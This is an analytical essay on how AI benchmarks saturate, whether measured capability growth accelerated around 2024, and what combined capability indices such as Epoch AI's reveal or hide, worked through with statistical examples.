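Correlation does affect how far apart a group of benchmarks saturate. If ten benchmarks come out on the same day, and their saturation intervals are drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6, some will saturate early and others late by chance. The largest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the last benchmark should saturate after about 24 + 1.54 × 6 = 33 months. By symmetry, the first should saturate after about 15 months.

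Now let the intervals correlate with each other at ρ. Each one can be split into a shared part and a part of its own, a construction that *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) also uses:

interval = 24 + 6 × (√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part)

The shared part moves all ten intervals by the same amount, so it can't affect the gaps between them. Those gaps depend only on the part specific to each benchmark, which now has a standard deviation of 6 × √(1 − ρ). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get averages for correlated variables like these from the averages for independent ones. With ρ = 0.73, the standard deviation is 6 × √0.27, or about 3.1 months, so the last benchmark should saturate after 24 + 1.54 × 3.1, or about 29 months.

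| Correlation between intervals | First to saturate | Average of the ten | Last to saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| 0.73 | 19 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

A suite of ten tests therefore saturates completely about four months sooner with a correlation of 0.73, and nine months sooner with a perfect correlation. The first test to saturate does so later than it would without correlation, and the average time to saturation stays exactly the same.

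The 0.73 is a stand-in for the correlation between saturation intervals, which nobody has measured. Ilić and Gignac reported 0.73 as the average correlation between models' scores on different tests, and the two correlations could differ a lot. In the one-number model, scores agree perfectly, but intervals still vary with each test's difficulty and slope. The intervals move together only to the extent that changes in the frontier's speed affect all of them.

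Correlation also makes the average of a single batch less predictable. If the ten intervals are independent, short and long ones mostly cancel out, and the batch average has a standard deviation of 1.9 months. With a correlation of 0.73, the standard deviation is 5.2 months. The expected interval is still 24 months, but the chance that a batch averages less than 18 months rises from below one in a thousand to about one in eight, and an average of more than 30 months is just as likely. So a single generation of benchmarks that all saturated quickly is weaker evidence of a trend than ten independent results would be.

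### What general models can add

General models can still shorten the average interval through other effects that tend to accompany correlation. One is that scores on a benchmark can improve without anyone choosing to work on it. When each task needed its own system, the interval included the time before a team took up the task. If two years passed before a team worked on a benchmark for translating a rare language, the benchmark's interval was two years longer than the formula gives. A general model can be tested on that benchmark the day it comes out, and scores can rise with every new model release. This shortens intervals most for neglected benchmarks and hardly at all for popular ones, which had teams working on them from the start.

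Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that recent models do nearly as well on tests that get less attention. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability once from the optimized-for benchmarks and once from the rest. The estimates from optimized-for benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, about two months of progress at the faster rate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

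But this comparison can't show that models do well on neglected tests without training for those kinds of tasks. A developer may train models for office tasks or coding without reporting a score on the office or coding test in the comparison. The data also came from Epoch AI's collection, which favours widely used benchmarks and so probably left out truly obscure ones.

One investment in computation can also raise every score. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. Ten times the computation therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units. Suppose ten teams each use a tenth of the available computing power to train a separate model for one task. If they pooled that power to train one model for all ten tasks, it would be about 0.39 units more capable than each separate model. At the average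 frontier growth of 0.55 units a year, this is a head start of about eight months on every task. The estimate is rough, because it comes from three families of general models, and a specialised model might need less computing power for its one task.

Pooling brings a single jump, though, and doesn't speed up later growth. If computing budgets quadruple every year, a small team and a large one both gain 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units a year. Tests that existed before the pooling would saturate about eight months sooner, but tests written afterwards to challenge the stronger model would last as long as before.

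A general model can shorten intervals permanently only if it makes growth itself faster. It could do so by attracting more investment, since a model that does many jobs has more customers. It could also spread better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that new methods would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year even with no increase in computing power, though plausible values run from 0.1 to 0.5. The developer of a general model has to find or adapt such a method only once, whereas teams building separate systems would each have to do so for their own task. How far the gain spreads would still depend on the method and the task, as in the reinforcement learning experiments.

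When a new test comes out, existing models also already have some of the skills it requires. Ho and colleagues date OTIS Mock AIME, for example, to 19 December 2024, two days after OpenAI released o1. In Epoch AI's data, o1 scored 73% on it, so the test was most of the way to saturation when it came out. GPT-5 passed 90% less than eight months later. A research group that had to build a competition-mathematics system from scratch would have started with a much lower score.

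Benchmark designers can cancel this advantage by making their tests harder, as they did with SuperGLUE. If they always pick tasks on which the best model scores 5%, each generation has the same starting score and the same distance to 90%, however much the model already knows. Prior skills shorten the time to saturation when designers don't or can't adjust the difficulty, perhaps because they take the questions from an exam written for people, or because experts struggle to write anything harder.

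### Why saturation dates bunch together

The formula treats capability as rising smoothly, but the public sees it rise in steps, when companies release models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 142.7 with o1 three months later. At the index's recent trend of 14 points a year, a rise of that size would take about five months. If the one-number model were exact, any benchmark on which a model needed an index value between those two to score 90% would have saturated the day o1 was released.

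Suppose 26 benchmarks were evenly spaced in difficulty, with one reaching 90% at each whole number on the index from 137 to 162. Because progress comes in such steps, all 26 would saturate on just ten dates. Twelve models set a new record after o1-mini, up to June 2026. Six benchmarks would saturate with o1, three each with o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and none with o3-pro or GPT-5 Pro.

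The exact counts are uncertain because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when it adds new results. In an earlier version of the index, the step from o1-mini to o1 was about four points, which would make four benchmarks saturate on the day of o1's release instead of six. But saturations would be bunched together with any sequence of steps.

Long waits between steps make the bunching worse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and that o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

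Large steps don't necessarily shorten the average time to saturation. Suppose a developer's ability grows by 0.6 units a year, and saturating a new test takes a model 0.9 units better than the best one available. If the developer constantly releases small improvements, the test lasts 18 months. If it releases one model a year, the test saturates at the second release, 12 to 24 months later depending on when in the year the test appeared, and the average is still 18 months.

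The result is different for a test whose difficulty doesn't depend on the latest model, such as an old exam. The developer may be able to build a good enough model months before releasing one. Waiting for the next release adds six months to the interval on average if releases are yearly, but less than four weeks if they come every seven weeks. More frequent releases can therefore shorten some intervals even if ability grows no faster. To avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster growth in ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs one version of its analysis on daily values taken from a line drawn between successive records.

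Designers add to the bunching of saturation dates when they write tests just beyond what current models can do. If ten groups work in the same season and each aims for a test on which the best model scores between 5% and 25%, the tests will be similarly difficult. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.689 units a year, all ten will reach 90% between 14 and 22 months after release. This can happen even if the tests cover unrelated subjects, because their designers aimed at the same models. If the starting scores had ranged from 1% to 70%, the saturation dates would have been spread over about two years.

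Ho and colleagues find that benchmark difficulties have risen over time along with capabilities, as this account would predict. They probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models yet score well enough on them to show where the curve bends. They also warn that many saturations in quick succession can wrongly suggest that progress has sped up, because the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are unknown. Even when capabilities grow steadily, a burst of saturations will occur whenever models reach a cluster of similar tests.

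Aiming just beyond current models has another drawback when progress speeds up, because models keep improving while designers write and check the benchmark. Suppose the designers of the illustrative test measured its distance from saturation, 0.85 units, six months before releasing it. At 0.352 units a year, the test would saturate 1.9 years after release instead of 2.4. At 0.689, it would saturate after about nine months instead of 1.2 years. Growth roughly doubles, but the time from release to saturation shrinks by a factor of 2.6. Designers could avoid this by aiming further ahead, but they would risk publishing a test on which every model scores near zero.

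### Separating shared growth from growth on one task

Saturation dates alone can't show why an interval became shorter, because faster growth, a higher starting score or a steeper slope could each produce the same date. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to measure the best model's score when each benchmark was released, the benchmark's slope, and how fast the frontier moved afterwards. They can often recover a missing starting score by running older models on the test, if those models are still available.

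Each gain in score can be converted into a gain in capability by dividing the change in ln(score / (1 − score)) by the test's slope. The last column of this table shows the result for three invented tests.

| Test | Slope | Score at start | Score a year later | Gain in points | Gain in capability units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 4 | 23% | 69% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Contract reading | 2 | 23% | 45% | 22 | 0.50 |
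| Software repair | 4 | 23% | 86% | 63 | 0.75 |

Scores rose twice as fast on the science questions as on contract reading, but only because the science test has a steeper slope. Both gains fit shared growth of 0.50 units. Software repair gained 0.25 units more than that, and the extra growth must come from something specific to that test, such as targeted training or leaked answers.

This only works if researchers estimate the slope separately from the growth. If they fit everything at once to a few years of scores, they can mistake the extra progress on software repair for a steeper slope, 6 instead of 4, and the task-specific growth disappears from the results. Comparing models released within a few months of each other gives a better estimate of the slope, because the frontier has had little time to move. That estimate can still be wrong, since some of those models may have had more targeted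 training than others.

Such comparisons need many models with scores on the same tests, under the same conditions. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, and outside groups ran many of the tests with different setups. The data still show some differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Repeating the comparison with each new release would show whether the differences grow as a company invests more in one kind of task.

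A snapshot of old and new benchmarks can't replace measurements over time. Akhtar and colleagues scored 60 widely used benchmarks on their saturation index, and 29 had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises the results as 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. If every benchmark lasted two or three years, age should make a much bigger difference. Newer benchmarks may saturate faster, or the old benchmarks that people still use may be the ones that happened to last.

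Tests also differ in ways that affect how soon they saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation on tests with more questions, probably because a larger test can still separate models whose scores are close. Keeping the questions private made no systematic difference once the researchers accounted for a benchmark's age. Comparing intervals from different years fairly would require matching the tests on size as well as on starting score and slope.

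Even equal growth on every test wouldn't settle whether one underlying ability had improved or developers had trained for each test separately. Two kinds of data would help. The first is the date each developer started training for a particular kind of task, which companies rarely publish. If scores on software repair grew faster than scores on other tests only after that date, and only for that developer's models, targeted training would be the likely cause. The second is every new model's score on tests of the kind Burnham proposed, which no developer has prepared for. If scores grew faster on the public tests than on these, the difference would measure the effect of preparation.

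## Has progress sped up on all kinds of test, or only on some?

Since 2024, AI models have improved about twice as fast as before on measures that combine many benchmarks. The evidence of a speed-up is clearest in mathematics and programming, and nobody has shown one for every kind of test. Researchers found no change of pace on one programming benchmark with an unusual format, and most tests of skills that are hard to grade are too new to have a trend. Models played one board game badly in July 2026, and it looked much easier for them by October. But on an August 2026 test of judging research proposals, almost all models scored close to chance.

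### The bend in 2024

The growth rates in the last section, 0.352 and 0.689 capability units a year, are the two slopes of a line with one bend. Ho and colleagues fitted this line to estimated capability against release date, using only models that were the most capable when they were released. They estimated the date of the bend along with the slopes. The best fit puts the bend in April 2024, and the second slope is 1.95 times the first.

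Ho and colleagues had set a doubling as their threshold for an acceleration, so this result falls just short. Their method also gives many false alarms. On simulated data in which capability grew at a constant rate, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise in the scores and the length of the period. If a doubling was as likely as not beforehand and the method caught every real one, a positive result would be right only about 72% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence.

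Some of that evidence comes from the testing group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that this length doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months afterwards, or 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI finds a smaller speed-up of 40% on METR's measure and dates it to October 2024. It also finds a 90% speed-up in April 2024 on its own Epoch Capabilities Index, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The index uses the same equation as Ho and colleagues and much the same scores, so it is not separate evidence from their work.

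Both groups connect the faster pace with reasoning models such as o1. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend. In Epoch AI's scores from late 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record had risen only to 127.3 by early April 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, then scored 132.3 in May. The bend may therefore fall in April partly because a period of slow progress after GPT-4 ended then. The scores are too rough to be sure, because the interval for GPT-4 alone runs from about 115 to 133.

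The faster rate seems to have lasted. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points. Ten more months at the old rate would have raised it to about 161, and at the new rate to about 166. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat an earlier high of 163, according to a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models were at the top by November. The comparison is approximate because old scores on the index change with each re-estimate.

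The same release can look different on a different mix of tests. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that GPT-6 Astra only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. Both scored 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

Combining scores into one number can also hide an uneven speed-up. Suppose scores on half of the benchmarks in an index kept rising at their old pace, while scores on the other half sped up. If all the benchmarks counted equally, scores on the second half would need to rise about 2.9 times as fast as before for the index to rise 1.95 times as fast. The index would look the same if scores on every benchmark rose 1.95 times as fast. Telling these two cases apart requires separate trends for different kinds of test.

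### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared trends on four measures. The first two were its own index and the logarithm of METR's task length. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several competitions and benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

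The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations below, y is the measure, t is years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Equation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a bend | At most one change of rate |
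| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

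A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even when the extra bends only follow noise, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the next six months, added one more observation, and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve ranked first.

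Progress since 2023 clearly departed from a single straight line on Epoch AI's index, METR's task length measure and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The result held with four ways of choosing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

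Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not name a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a lot for forecasts, since a straight line for reasoning models implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies explosive progress. Separating out reasoning models also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because by April 2026 everyone knew which group of models had turned out to be important.

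The three measures overlap. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the mathematics index and Epoch AI's general index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated tests would be.

### Why mathematics and programming?

Epoch AI notes that the measures showing acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. Reinforcement learning requires scoring a huge number of attempts. Running a program against a set of tests is easy, but judging a business plan takes an expert or another model, and either may be wrong. Developers also publicly said they were working on these two fields. Gains may have been smaller where answers are harder to check, although some training gains carried over to related tasks in the experiments described in an earlier section.

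Automatic checking also affects which trends researchers can measure. It makes benchmarks cheap to run on every new model, so mathematics and programming have some of the longest series of comparable scores. Epoch AI says its study was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. So the fields with enough data to show an acceleration are largely those where reinforcement learning would be expected to cause one.

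WeirdML V2 complicates this explanation because it is a programming test that a computer marks, yet a single straight line predicted its trend best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that is right, acceleration depends on how closely a test resembles what developers train for, in its working conditions as well as its subject.

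Alternatively, progress on WeirdML V2 may have sped up without the data being able to show it, because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Suppose a test gets a new record every three months, and each record strays from the true trend by about 2 points. Five records over one year would fix the rate of progress only to within about 5 points a year either way, so a true rate of 8 points a year could look like anything from 3 to 13. Nine records over two years would narrow the margin to about 2 points. With only one year of early data, a researcher could easily miss a 50% increase in the rate of progress. WeirdML V2 is therefore a reason to doubt that progress sped up on every test, but it doesn't establish that progress on this one continued at the same rate.

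### One set of runs, two trends

Whether progress has sped up can differ even within a single benchmark. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models from 2023 to 2026 design experiments in AI research. On each of eight open-ended tasks, the model chose experiments, a separate fixed AI system wrote the code, and the model drew conclusions and chose the next experiments. Sherburn compared the results with the best attempt by a human expert at each task.

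The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model that reaches the expert's score with half as much computing time on experiments has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that. But Sherburn also compared the models by their final scores on the same tasks, and by that measure performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

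Both trends can be correct if extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains in score. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 10 hours of computing, 60 after 20 hours and 65 after 40. Models that score 50, 60 and 65 in 10 hours then have multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. The step from 60 to 65 adds half as many points as the step from 50 to 60, but both steps double the multiplier. Steady or even slowing progress in scores can therefore look like an acceleration in the multiplier.

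The multiplier is the more useful number for estimating how much AI could save on research. But a break in the trend that appears in one unit and not in another is weak evidence that progress on a skill has sped up. Benchmark scores have a similar problem near their ceilings, so Epoch AI converts them to an index before looking for a change of pace.

### What the saturated benchmarks have in common

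Another way to look for uneven progress is to ask which kinds of benchmark have saturated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index for 60 text benchmarks. It compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce. If their scores, as shares between 0 and 1, are s₁ and s₅, and the benchmark has n questions, the steps are:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

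R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores separate. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 90%. SE is then 0.086, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 29 benchmarks with high saturation, 14 are in the very high group.

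That count depends on an unusual formula for sampling error, which divides by the square root of n instead of the standard n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With n itself, the example's SE would be 0.019 and its index about 0.01, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

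The formula also has no term for the ceiling, so a test that has only stagnated can get a high index too.

Older benchmarks were only slightly more saturated than newer ones, but in an analysis of many features together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Popularity, measured by citations or appearances in companies' reports, added little predictive power beyond age.

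Tests assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Their questions may probe more deeply, or they may just be harder, which would delay saturation as the last section described. The groups also differed in age, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on keeping questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks became highly saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four did. Even if none had, that would have been fairly weak evidence that privacy protects a benchmark. The study therefore leaves open whether privacy helps.

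Shared progress would produce high saturation across many kinds of test, but so would separate work on each kind, and the sample favours tests that received such work. Benchmarks drawn from company reports had to appear in at least five of them. Others came from heavily cited papers and targeted searches, so a test that developers and other researchers had ignored was unlikely to be included.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* has a similar bias, because its 52 benchmarks all come from the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By August 2025, the top score was at least 80% on 27 of them. Most of these were tests of common sense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge or reading comprehension. Models had reached 80% on far fewer of the tests of programming, or of skills such as using tools and following instructions.

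Most of the programming tests were recent, so these results don't show that programming lagged behind. Six of the seven programming benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025, as do 11 of the 13 in the group that includes tool use. The reading and common-sense tests mostly date from 2018 or 2019. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 23 came out in 2024 or 2025. We can therefore infer little about the pace of progress from the categories. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, one of the programming tests, passed 80% within months of the study.

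### Learning a board game

Learning from experience was the clearest case of a skill that seemed to lag. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests this skill by having models repeatedly play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The models get the rules, can keep notes between games, and can complete up to 21 objectives.

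At first, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got no better over 30 games, and all scored far below an experienced player, who could complete 20 objectives. Careless players lose cards from their deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The experienced player lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also tried few of the possible decks, though choosing a good one can double the achievable score.

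Scores on this test had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because general progress had made newer models play better from the first game. Epoch AI saw no evidence of improvement in the ability to learn during play, which the test was meant to measure.

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists that researcher's reports. The card let players avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card to keep the test focused on learning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models can score higher on average than the median human player and occasionally match the best. The human results come from 13 people, who had up to 60 hours each.

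Part of the rise since July comes from changes in scoring. Epoch AI first reported the average of the last fifth of the games and now reports the better of the last two. If a model's score varies by about two objectives from game to game, the better of two games is about one objective higher than the average. The instructions also now make it clearer that the model must discover the 21 objectives itself.

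Another of Epoch AI's measurements avoids this problem. It tests whether a model learns from experience by comparing its score after eight practice games with its score without practice, using the better of two games in each case. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

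Two dates are too few to tell whether this skill suddenly began improving faster or improved steadily until models' notes were good enough to affect their play. An outside audit in July also found that the set-up probably understated what models could learn. For example, the auditors suggested warning models before the software condensed their earlier work into a summary, but Epoch AI decided that coping without a warning was part of the skill.

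Scores on other tests that involve unfamiliar games rose at about the same time. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI reported in October that models which could barely win the card game Slay the Spire months earlier were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. These gains are consistent with a shared improvement, but a computer can score all of these games, so developers could also have trained models on large numbers of similar ones.

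### Judging research

Models have made less visible progress where the right answer depends on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

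A model passes an item if it chooses the same proposal as the researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The lowest score was about 41%, according to Baig and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agent work.

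TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a real improvement of five points between generations would probably go undetected. So TASTE can show that models are well behind researchers, but it can't yet show how fast the models are improving.

The models seem to have a particular bias rather than no judgement at all. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question, while guessing would get nine right on average. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the models' judgements depend too much on how well a proposal answers the question and too little on whether it would be good research. Such a bias could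 pull scores below chance, and training might fix it quickly.

TASTE and TasteVal are both meant to measure research taste, yet Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on TasteVal. The difference fits the pattern in mathematics and programming. In TasteVal, the model runs experiments and can respond to the results. In TASTE, the correct answer is simply whatever experienced researchers prefer, and the model gets no feedback before it chooses.

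Other recent tests of research judgement also gave mixed results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what scientists in the same fields published the following year. The models matched the scientists on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Because the two studies found different weaknesses, research judgement may be several skills that improve at different rates.

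Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led its index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes one of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. This is his impression, based partly on other users' complaints. These results describe how good models are at one date, not how fast they are improving, and a skill can be far behind while improving as fast as any other.

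### Why the failures are easy to find

Tests that models fail get more attention than tests they pass. If the best model scores 95% on a new benchmark, the benchmark is of little use for comparing models, so its designers will probably make it harder or never publish it. A benchmark with a top score of 15% is more useful and more newsworthy. So there will always be new tests on which AI does badly, however fast it improves.

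Choosing tests by their low scores can also make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose designers try ten possible tests, the models' true score on each is 30%, and early problems with prompts or software shift each measured score by about 10 points in either direction. The lowest measured score will be about 15% on average. If the designers publish that test and then fix the problems, the score will double without any improvement in the models. EBR-bench had some of these features, with a low first result, an audit that found weaknesses in the set-up, and several changes of method within three months.

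Launches of new benchmarks keep drawing attention to skills that AI seems to lack. Companies' release tables have the opposite bias, because developers have more reason to show a large gain than a test on which a new model did no better than the old one. Someone who reads only these tables will think that progress is speeding up on everything.

To compare the pace of progress fairly, researchers would need to choose a varied set of tests before seeing any scores, including some that a computer can't mark, then run every new model on all of them for several years. Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks outside mathematics and programming to its study of acceleration, but a test introduced in 2026 can't show how fast models were improving in 2023 unless someone also runs older models on it.

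## What can one capability score tell us, and what does it hide?

A single capability score can rank general models released years apart and roughly predict how they will do on tests they haven't taken. It can't show where a model is unusually strong or weak, or whether the score reflects one broad ability or how broadly the developer trained the model. Adding benchmarks that closely agree with those already in the score provides little new information.

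### Nineteen benchmarks can count as one or two

Gemini 3 set nineteen benchmark records when it came out. If those benchmarks usually rank models in the same order, a few of the records would have been enough to predict most of the others, so the nineteen records are not nineteen separate pieces of evidence that it was better than its rivals.

The effective number of benchmarks measures this overlap. Suppose a researcher standardises the scores, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 between models, and then averages K benchmarks for each model. If the benchmarks are independent, high scores on some cancel low scores on others, and the averages have a variance of only 1/K. If every pair correlates at r, less cancels out, and the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The effective number is how many independent benchmarks would give averages with that same variance:

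effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

For nineteen benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, this is 19/(1 + 18 × 0.73) = 19/14.14, or about 1.3. If they correlate at 0.43, it is about 2.2.

| Benchmarks averaged | Effective number at r = 0 | At r = 0.43 | At r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 19 | 19 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

However many benchmarks go into the average, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.4 for a correlation of 0.73.

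Overlap between the nineteen benchmarks also makes it less surprising for one model to beat the median on all of them. If the benchmarks were independent, a model picked at random would have about a one in 500,000 chance of doing so. If scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.73, the chance is about one in seven. At a correlation of 0.43, it is about one in thirty.

The formula assumes that every benchmark has the same variance and equal weight in the average. The correlations can differ, because the variance of the average depends only on their mean.

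When judging a new release, we should calculate r, the correlation between benchmark scores, using models that came out at about the same time. Epoch AI warns that including much older models raises the correlation, but the fact that Gemini 3 beats GPT-2 XL on everything doesn't show whether it beat its 2025 rivals in many separate ways.

Nobody knows this correlation precisely for the leading models. The 0.73 is the average from Ilić and Gignac's data, and the 0.43 comes from only four models, those in the last period of Krakauer's study. Krakauer's detrended scores, which also compare models as if they were the same age, correlated at 0.71 and give an effective number of 1.4. Random error also lowers correlations, so noisy tests can raise the effective number even if they measure the same thing.

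Whether a low effective number is a problem depends on what the average is for. If the shared part of the scores is the ability a researcher wants to measure, the average of nineteen tests correlated at 0.73 measures it very well, because the shared part makes up 98% of the variance in the averages. But if something else raises all the scores together, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, averaging won't remove its effect. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in a model's estimated performance by a factor of about √n, which is 4.4 for nineteen tasks. If the errors correlated at 0.73, the factor would be only about 1.2.

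### What Epoch AI's index does well

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses the score equation from earlier, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

This lets the index compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the index. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a steep one of 0.21. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an index value of about 150, and a score of 49% on WeirdML to about 145, so a model with the first score would rank above a model with the second. The comparison is possible because other models took both tests, and their scores show how the two benchmarks relate.

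Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% for each model, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. It also publishes a 90% interval for each model's capability score, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed at 130 and 150 to set the scale. The intervals describe the other models' positions relative to those two.

The best evidence that the index measures something useful comes from METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of these lengths from their capability estimates, using about 60% of the models METR had measured and keeping the rest to check the predictions. The estimates predicted 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). Each extra unit of capability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long.

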